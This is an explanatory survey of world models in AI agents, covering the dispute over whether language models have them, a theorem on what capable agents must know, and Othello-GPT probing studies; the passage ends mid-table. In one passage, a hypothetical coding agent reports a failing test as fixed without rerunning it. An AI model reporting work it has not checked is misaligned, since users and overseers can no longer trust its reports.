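# World models and tool use in current AI systems: how far they support agency and where they remain brittle

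## World models, tools and agents: the terms and the dispute

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, especially in response to its own actions. The term matters most for agents, which pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Many current agents are built around a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and use software tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Researchers disagree about where such an agent's predictions come from and how reliable they are.

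### From Craik to reinforcement learning

The idea of a world model predates AI research. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik counted the "power of predicting events" among the most fundamental properties of thought. He gave the example of engineers, who can work out a safe bridge design in advance instead of building haphazardly and seeing whether the bridge collapses. Similarly, an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out several actions in the model and carry out only the best. Craik thought that calculating machines shared this predictive power with nervous systems.

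Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a late-1960s program, answered questions about toy blocks using a hand-made model of a tabletop, but the method did not work in messier settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models and declared that "the world is its own best model". That view still has defenders, including the psychologist Elan Barenholtz, who argues in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* that neither brains nor language models hold an inner picture of the world. He argues that both feed each output back in to produce the next.

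Neural networks revived Craik's idea because they can learn a model from experience. Much of this work is in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed. A model-free learner uses the rewards to adjust its policy directly. A model-based learner also learns to predict what each action will do and uses those predictions when choosing an action.

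Reinforcement-learning researchers define a world model fairly strictly, as a system that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave almost the same definition in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April.

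### A robot and two doors

A small example makes these terms precise. A robot in a hallway has to reach its charging dock through one of two doors. Each push on a door takes one minute. The right door always opens, and the dock is five minutes beyond it. The left door sticks and opens on 60% of pushes, but the dock is two minutes beyond it.

The state is the set of facts that matter for what happens next, which here means the robot's position. The actions are pushing left and pushing right. The transition rule, written P(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each next state once the present state and the action are fixed:

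P(through the left door | in the hallway, push left) = 0.6
P(still in the hallway | in the hallway, push left) = 0.4

The robot's software plans by running this rule forward while the robot stands still. It copies the present state, then picks an action and draws a next state according to the probabilities, repeating these two steps until the simulated robot reaches the dock. Each simulated run is called a rollout. Over many rollouts, repeatedly pushing left averages about 3.7 minutes (1.67 pushes, then the two-minute drive), against six minutes for the right door, so the robot pushes left.

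Now suppose the left door never sticks, but somebody locks it on 40% of days. The first push still works 60% of the time, so the old rule predicts it accurately. But if the first push fails, every later push fails too, and a robot that keeps to its plan stays in the hallway until its battery dies. The state therefore has to include the lock. The best plan is then to push left once and go right if the door stays shut, which takes 4.6 minutes on average. A model can predict the next step accurately and still lead to a bad longer plan because it omits a fact that later steps depend on.

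The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, describes planning as estimating which sequences of actions lead to high utility, meaning rewards minus costs. These estimates draw partly on memories of similar situations and partly on mental simulation, which allows for actions nobody has tried before. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes planning backwards from the goal, by fixing the desired result first and then using the predictive model to compute which interventions would bring it about.

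### Language models and the agent loop

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. During training, software compares the network's prediction with the word that follows and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable. To produce text, the software picks a word from the predictions, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network can take into account only as much text and as many images at one time as fit in its context window, which has a limited size.

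A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before it answers or acts. This text is added to the context window, where it influences every later word. The model can therefore write down a possible action and its likely result, then drop the action if the result looks bad. This process is a rollout in prose, and its quality depends on how accurately the model predicts results.

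Both kinds of model can only produce output. The harness, the software around the model, turns that output into actions by running a loop. It places the goal, a description of the available tools and the history so far in the context window. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request such as "run this test" or "open this page". Developers train models to write these requests in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request, the harness adds the result to the context window, and the model runs again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

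Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that evaluators should judge an agent's complete run, written as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ) of observations o and actions a. In their invented example, a coding agent is asked to fix a failing test. It runs the test, reads the files, guesses that a "<" comparison should be "<=", and makes the change. It reruns the test, which fails in a different way. The agent then edits the file again, partly overwrites its own correction by restoring the original "<", and reports the test as fixed without running it. Each step could seem reasonable by itself, but the agent kept no accurate account of the file's state, so it could not foresee what its second edit would do.

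### Four places for a world model

According to Upreti and colleagues, the world model of a language-model agent is usually spread across weights, prompts, data stores, tools and control code. Four places are worth distinguishing, and the locked-door example can illustrate each.

The weights may contain a general expectation, learned from millions of texts, that some doors stick and others have locks. This knowledge is broad and immediately available, but nobody can simply read it off the weights, and correcting it usually takes more training.

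The context window can hold a note such as "left door locked this morning, go right". The note takes effect immediately and adding it uses almost no compute, but it can be lost when a task outgrows the window. Many harnesses then replace older material with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may omit the note.

The agent can also write a program, such as a function that takes the robot's position, the state of the lock and an action and returns the new position. This executable world model has a practical advantage over a note because the agent can run it against everything observed so far, find the first wrong prediction and fix the code. It can then search thousands of rollouts with little compute. The program still covers only the variables its author included, so a function that omits the lock would strand the robot just as before.

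Finally, a separate neural network can learn from recordings to predict what the robot's camera will show after each movement. A learned simulator can pick up regularities that are hard to write as rules, such as how a heavy door swings. It needs a lot of data, and small errors can grow as a rollout feeds each prediction into the next. Much recent press coverage uses "world model" only in this sense. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026), for example, describes world models as groundwork for systems that simulate the physical world, or a useful approximation of it.

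Upreti and colleagues recommend moving as much as possible out of the weights and into explicit structures that people and programs can inspect. One of their reasons is that when a tool returns something that contradicts an earlier belief, current agents may paraphrase the result until it seems to agree, instead of retracting the belief. An explicit store of facts makes retraction a definite operation. They present this as a design argument and leave the experiments to later work.

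### Degrees of agency

Agency, in the sense of acting repeatedly on what a system measures, is a matter of degree. A thermostat has some, and a system that spends three days rewriting a company's billing software has more. It has four dimensions: the variety of environments a system can handle, the length of its tasks, the reliability of its results, and how well it recovers from errors without step-by-step direction.

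Researchers commonly measure task length by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They measure reliability by pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, which might be acceptable for drafting emails but would be far too low for issuing refunds.

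An agent that can recover from errors completes long tasks more often. Suppose each step of a task carries a 1% chance of an error that will ruin the whole task unless the agent repairs it. Without repairs, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the figure rises to about 90%, even though it makes just as many mistakes. Some errors produce an error message. Many do not, and the agent will notice those only if it had some expectation to compare the result with. A world model can supply that expectation, which is its most direct connection to agency.

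### The dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, calls the term a buzzword without a single agreed definition and collects several that differ in substance. One includes any internal representations that simulate aspects of the outside world. Another requires the representations to preserve the environment's causal structure, as far as the agent's tasks require it. A great many systems meet the looser definition.

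Mitchell borrows a ranking of candidate world models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, based on the questions each can answer. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes the forces can answer what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, so a model inside a network needs another part of the network to use it. How that works, in machines or in brains, is poorly understood.

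By 2026 Mitchell's criticism of the term "world model" had become stronger. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese feature article, reports that Mitchell worries the industry will use it as a catch-all label for every gap between present AI and human-level intelligence. The article also distinguishes simulators that people can explore, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from a model inside an agent, which the agent consults before it acts.

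Beneath the muddle there is a real disagreement, with three main positions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a large network that learns to predict the next word "is learning a world model", since text is "a projection of the world". When a story mentions that a woman put her key in a coat pocket and, ten pages later, that she reached for it, a network that has kept track of the key can better predict the next words. Training favours whatever internal structure reduces the prediction error, and on this argument, the structure that does so best over enough text is a compressed model of the things the text is about. Quanta Magazine lists the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah among those who share the view, and describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as betting that adding video and 3D simulations to text will make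 such models form. The article is skeptical, because thousands of disconnected rules of thumb can also reduce the error, and they may contradict one another as soon as circumstances change.

LeCun thinks that language models lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect and that a different architecture has to supply it. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, covered in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he started from a premise close to Craik's, that a system acting in the physical or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. Otherwise, nobody can be sure that it will act safely or finish the task. He said that next-word prediction does well where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable than language. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in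 AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he acknowledges that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams but complains that robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. His alternative predicts abstract features of a scene instead of words or pixels. He also has a financial stake in this approach, since he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company built on it with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

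Sutskever could accept LeCun's premise that the network predicts words. They disagree about whether the network therefore lacks a dependable model of what the words describe, and the premise alone does not establish this. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, call the inference a fallacy of re-description, because describing what a network does as next-word prediction cannot settle which mechanisms do it. LeCun's better evidence is the trouble with robots, but this bears mainly on physical skill and much less on file systems or online shops, where text records most of what matters.

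The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related criticism for longer. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointed out that newer models had quickly fixed most of the failures on Marcus's published lists. Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but replied that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained, because they had mostly seen more data about how people use words. Both could be right, since a system may get an example right because it has a better world model or because it has seen more examples like it, and only testing it in situations far from its training data can show which. In December 2025 Marcus still held that world models are the key to human-level AI, in Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models*.

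The remaining position keeps the language model and puts the world model outside it. In Tenenbaum's version, the language model translates a question and its background into a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how a situation works and how uncertain each part is. A separate procedure then runs the program to calculate what is probably true or what would be a good action. Because the language model only has to understand language, it can be much smaller. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer-vision researcher, proposes a similar division in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, with the language model as an interface and a separate world model as the memory for space and time. An obvious objection, based on the history of SHRDLU, is that hand-written models do not scale. Tenenbaum replies that language models can now write much of the code, so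 models that once took weeks to program should soon take a day or less. This answers the objection about labour but does not guarantee that the program contains the right variables.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games and used them to play. Marcus, a critic of the company, had wanted something of this sort for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result extraordinarily vindicating, but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and that little was public about how the system works.

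## A proof that capable agents must model their environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one class of agents must have a model of their environment, which limits Brooks's claim that an agent can act well by reacting to the world without one. If an agent succeeds often enough at a sufficiently wide range of long tasks, an observer can work out the environment's transition rule from the agent's choices alone, so the agent must have learned that rule in some form. The result holds for any architecture and training method, including model-free reinforcement learning. It is much less clear whether it covers the agents people use today.

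### The agent and its goals

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the exact state, and it can eventually reach any state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

A simple goal is to bring about certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a larger goal may offer a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes six steps and is the longer option, the goal has depth six.

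The agent deterministically maps a goal and the history so far to an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

### The theorem

Write Pₛₛ′(a) for the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. For any maximum depth n greater than 1, the agent's policy fully determines an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) of that probability, with an error that satisfies

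|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and δ is 0.2. The error is then at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 41, and about 0.011 at depth 4,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have an accurate model if it maintains that failure rate on deep enough goals.

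The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing some outcome, the error bound at depth 41 is about 0.008, eight times the probability. An agent could meet the condition and still have no usable estimate of a rare accident's probability.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure that anyone with access to the agent could run. Take a robot in a hallway and a door that opens on 70% of pushes. The experimenter knows the robot's failure rate but not the 70%, and gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

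- turn left first, then push the door 20 times in all, with the door opening at most k times;
- turn right first, then push the door 20 times in all, with the door opening more than k times.

The first turn has no effect on the door. It only commits the robot to one of the two outcomes, as a bet would. After that the robot has to keep coming back to the hallway and pushing, and since it can always get back eventually and has no time limit, only the door determines whether it succeeds. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes 20 tosses of a bent coin:

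| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.8% | 77.2% | turn right |
| 13 | 39.2% | 60.8% | turn right |
| 14 | 58.4% | 41.6% | turn left |
| 15 | 76.2% | 23.8% | turn left |

The experimenter raises k one step at a time and watches the first turn. A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 14, and 14/20 gives 0.7. (For small failure rates the paper subtracts a half from k first, which gives 0.675 here and a tighter bound in general.)

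An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but only slightly. With δ = 0.4, it can choose the worse option only where that option is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true only at k = 13 and k = 14, so the switch comes at 13, 14 or 15 and the estimate lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the hallway and pushing and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so a goal with twenty pushes has depth 41. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition rule.

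### Why longer goals demand a better model

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state need not contain such a model, because to act perfectly it needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. For example, if it prefers the right-hand door to the left-hand one, the right-hand door is at least as likely to open, but the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.01. No procedure can extract a bound on either probability from the agent's choices.

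An error too small to affect an agent's choices on a short goal can lead it to choose badly on a longer one. Suppose a robot estimates the probability that a push opens the door at 0.65, when the true value is 0.7. For a single push it still makes the right bet, "opens", because both values are above one half. For 20 pushes and k = 13, it bets that the door will open at most 13 times, which has a 39% chance of success, while the alternative has 61%. For 200 pushes and k = 130, it bets on "at most 130", which has only about a 7% chance of success.

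### What it means to contain a model

The agent "contains" a world model only in an informational sense. The transition probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices, so its complete policy provides, in principle, everything needed to simulate the environment. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would also contain a world model in this sense, although nothing in it would resemble a simulation. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

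The proof avoids a weakness in the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Under that theorem, a policy that always takes the same action can count as a model. The newer theorem requires predictions about what each action does. It needs only the agent's behaviour, unlike experiments that look for a model in a network's internal activity, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. It therefore cannot show where the model is. A language-model agent's model might be in its weights, its notes, a program it wrote or an external simulator.

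The paper concludes that there is no "model-free path" to general agents and that this favours architectures with an explicit world model, such as LeCun's. The second conclusion is doubtful. If a network trained without an explicit model met the theorem's conditions, it would have learned a world model anyway, as Sutskever expects. The theorem does not show which kind of training produces a world model more efficiently.

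The paper's experiment used agents that had explicit world models by design. They learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and five actions. With 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.031, compared with 0.155 for agents with 500 steps. The experiment shows that the extraction works without looking inside the agent, but it provides no evidence that world models arise in agents built without them.

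### Do language-model agents qualify?

Taken literally, the theorem's assumptions exclude language-model agents that use computers. Websites change, a deleted file may be gone for good, and an agent sees only a small part of a computer's state. Language models also usually pick words partly at random, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent's choices involve no randomness.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that chooses between the two outcomes by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

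Uneven competence is a bigger problem. If an agent always fails at even one goal that a perfect agent could achieve, δ equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Real agents have many such goals. Every agent in the experiment also failed completely at some goals, yet the extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for average failure, again allowing randomness, but its error bound has an extra term that longer goals do not remove. If an agent falls short by 5% on average, the bound on the average error never drops below five percentage points.

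Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the theorem's goals unnatural and object that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This is largely fair, since hardly anyone asks an agent to make a door open at most 13 times in 20. But simpler goals can also be used to recover the probabilities. Cifuentes used choices such as "three openings in a row" against "one failure to open". For the 70% door, these have chances of 34% and 30%, so a perfect agent picks the openings. Four openings in a row have a chance of only 24%, so the agent picks the failure instead. Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. With goals of this kind, the error for a non-random agent shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

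A more important limitation for Brooks's view is that all the evidence in the proof comes from the agent's first action, before it has observed any results, so the agent must already know how the door behaves. A robot that starts without this knowledge, tries the door a few times and adapts would fail these tests, though it might do very well on ordinary tasks that let it look first. The theorem would apply to such a robot only after it had learned. It therefore shows that agents that must commit early need a model to be generally competent, but shows this much less clearly for agents that can explore first.

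The theorem also does not cover an environment whose rules change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed that an agent that copes with a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, one that captures which variables influence which. According to the 2025 paper, this takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment. An agent can know exactly what tends to follow each action and still not know which of two variables causes the other, which matters once somebody alters one of them.

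### When part of the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds under partial observation. Cifuentes gave the first answer, showing that it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. The test goals refer to the true states, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete the required number of attempts, so it can succeed without ever knowing where it is, as long as it makes the right bet at the start. If the goals refer to observations instead, the theorem fails, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof.

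More useful results concern predictions of what the agent will observe rather than the hidden state. Goyal and Yadav show in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of its observations if the experimenter can reset the environment and recreate earlier situations, at least approximately. Nayebi's result requires no resets and has the agent bet on future observations. If the agent can choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, varying those odds reveals the event's probability. Yes-or-no bets alone are not enough, since an agent makes the same bet whether that probability is 60% or 90%.

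Nayebi's result on memory explains the trouble with the locked door in the earlier example. The door looks the same before the first push, when it has a 60% chance of opening, and after a failed push, when it has none. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two situations, the robot has to bet the same way in both and will choose the wrong bet in one of them. Its best policy is then always to bet on "stays shut". Before the first push, this bet succeeds 40% of the time instead of the achievable 60%, a loss of one third. After a failed push it loses nothing, so the average loss is one sixth. To do better, the robot must remember the failed push. A language-model agent that loses a crucial note in compaction would have the same problem.

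### Competence in some places only

An agent that is good at some things and bad at others needs only a partial model of its environment. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves a matching result for actions that reliably have their intended effect in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. An agent that plans well with those actions must have an accurate model of them, but the proof doesn't show that it must model anything else accurately.

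Another experiment used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. One version searched over all possible moves. The other first asked a language model which moves were feasible and considered only those. With three blocks, the unrestricted search found no rewarding state in its four simulations, while the restricted search needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one. With seven blocks, the unrestricted search's plans scored −0.84 when carried out, and the restricted search's plans scored 0.21. These are averages over only four runs, and searching fewer moves might explain the gain even if the language model predicted every move equally well.

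Harwood and colleagues quantify how little a narrow agent has to know about its environment. They consider an agent optimal for a single reward function, in an environment about which the observer initially knows nothing. With 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives the observer exactly 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information. A full description of such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits is far too little to specify them with any precision. An agent can therefore be optimal for one task and still lack most of the model it would need for another.

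## Othello-GPT: a board state learned from move lists

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out where its world model is and what form it takes. In the best-known attempt, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model's internal activity encoded the positions of the discs, although its training data never included a board. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match.

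### The game and the training

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. The players take turns placing a disc, which must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. If Black opens at E3, the white disc on E4 turns black, and if White replies at D3, the black disc on D4 turns white. A move list records only "E3, D3", so anyone who wants to know the next legal moves has to work out the flips.

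Othello-GPT is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It has eight layers, or stages of processing, and about 25 million weights. Each layer produces a list of 512 numbers for each move. The network's vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did worse, at 5.17%. To test for memorisation, they trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was only 0.02%. The network had therefore not memorised whole games, though it could have memorised many small regularities.

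### Reading the board and changing it

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues recorded its activity during many games and trained probes to predict from it whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the 512 activation values, was wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than its 26.7% error on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, had an error rate as low as 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

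Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed at the time. The network's activity might contain only a compressed copy of the move list, and a nonlinear probe might be powerful enough to work out the board from that copy. The probe's poor results on the untrained network weaken this objection but do not remove it, since training could make the move list easier to decode.

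Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation. The board could be present in the activity while the network predicts moves in some other way. To test this, Li and colleagues took a partly played game, chose one disc and adjusted the activity x at the latest move until the probe read the opposite colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each small step. The network's weights and the move list stay the same. Later layers can use unedited activity from earlier moves, which can partly undo the edit, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

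*Emergent World Representations* reports how well the network's predictions matched the legal moves after its internal activity was edited to encode a different board. If N moves were legal on that board, they were compared with the network's top N predictions, and each illegal move included or legal move missed counted as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the unedited network. On boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Since only the activity had changed, the network must use the part that encodes the board to predict moves.

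Experiments with smaller networks show why this test is necessary. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained single-layer versions of Othello-GPT, the smallest of which still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe could read most of the board from these networks, but editing their internal representation of the board did not change their moves to match. In their eight-layer version, edits worked in the middle layers but failed in the last two, where the probe was near its most accurate.

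### Mine, yours and empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the label for each colour switches when the turn changes.

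Let o be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when o × t = +1. A linear probe can add multiples of o and t but cannot multiply them together, so it cannot recover the colour, though it can read o directly. Linear probes on the original network reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% for black and white.

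The edit also became simpler. Each probe supplies a direction d, a list of 512 numbers that corresponds to, say, "E6 is mine", and the edit adds a multiple of it to the activity at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

In a toy version with three numbers instead of 512, the middle number records who owns E6, with −1 for "yours" and +1 for "mine". If x = (0.2, −1, 0.5), d = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2, adding αd to x gives x′ = (0.2, 1, 0.5), which changes the recorded owner from "yours" to "mine". In the real network, this method left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02.

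This persuaded Mitchell, who had tried with collaborators to disprove the result and failed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later tested how much of the board can be predicted from a summary of the moves that leaves out flips. Using only who placed each disc, one can get 80% of squares right in the black and white coding, more than the linear probe's 74%. In the "mine" and "yours" coding, the summary gets 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the network's activity must reflect most of the flips.

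Whether a network uses a board also depends on the game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) compares networks of the same architecture trained on Othello and on three simplified versions. In the table, a probe score of 0 is no better than always guessing each square's most common content, and 1 is perfect. The edit score runs from −1, when the predictions still fit the old board, to +1, when they fit the new one.

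| Rules | Linear probe score | Best edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.83 |
| Place next to own disc, with flips | 0.947 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.93 |

In the last version, every game fills in the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour follows from its square and the network does not need to represent colour separately. The board can be read perfectly from the network, but the edits have no effect. This fits Nayebi's point that an agent need not track distinctions that its goals never depend on. The third version is less clear-cut, because colour still affects which moves are legal. An edit fitted to a single point in the game worked at that point, with a score of +0.86, so the network probably uses colour but encodes it differently as the game goes on.

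### One algorithm or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer like Othello-GPT cannot track a whole game by starting from the opening position and updating the board after every move. It would need one layer per move, and a game can last up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it must work out the board in fewer sequential steps.

According to Mitchell, a group of student researchers proposed in 2024 that the shortcut is a large collection of local rules. One neuron, for example, implements the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". These rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board.

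Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for rule-based neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is D1 theirs?". Trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the corresponding trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

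Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons that respond to one line of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made it legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line did. The rules are therefore real and fairly specific, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. They mention one candidate, which is a set of circuits found by another researcher. These circuits carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow local rules.

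The network also has more than one way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it gets the complete board right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in these endgames, with 0.11 errors per position.

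A collection of local rules can count as a world model under the criteria that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A simple function must be able to recover the state of the world from the network's activity, but no equally simple function may recover it from the input or the output alone. The represented state must also affect the output. The criteria do not restrict how the network computes the state, so the method need not be efficient. They also allow approximate models, and the paper describes Othello-GPT as having a world model while also relying on brittle rules of thumb.

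Mitchell sets a higher standard for a world model, which she thinks should be compressed and easy to use. She compares Othello-GPT's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by combining many circles. She doubts that the rules could adapt to a 10×10 board.

Local rules are weaker evidence against a general method than they may seem, because a network that checks 60 squares at once needs separate parts for separate squares, even if every part applies the same rule. The practical question is whether the rules still work in unusual positions. The edits to impossible boards are encouraging, but they test only the step from board to legal moves, not the step from moves to board, where a faulty rule could do the most damage.

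### Searching for illegal chess moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested both steps together in chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, one for every combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three had games played by people or chess programs (500,000, 8 million and 16 million). Some models learned to predict the next move in the usual way, and others learned to spread their predictions evenly over all legal moves. Half of each kind also learned to report the board position.

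On the usual measure, the share of moves that are legal in test games, the models trained on the largest datasets scored 99.75% to 99.98%. The researchers then had each model play Black in 1,000 games against an attacker that made only legal moves and won as soon as the model made an illegal one. The strongest attacker used the model's probabilities to choose the move that made some illegal reply most likely.

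The table shows the share of games in which this happened for two models trained to predict the next move. The last column shows the second model's result when the test follows 60 random opening moves, 30 by each side.

| White's moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The model's own favourites | 17% | 29% | 35% |
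| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

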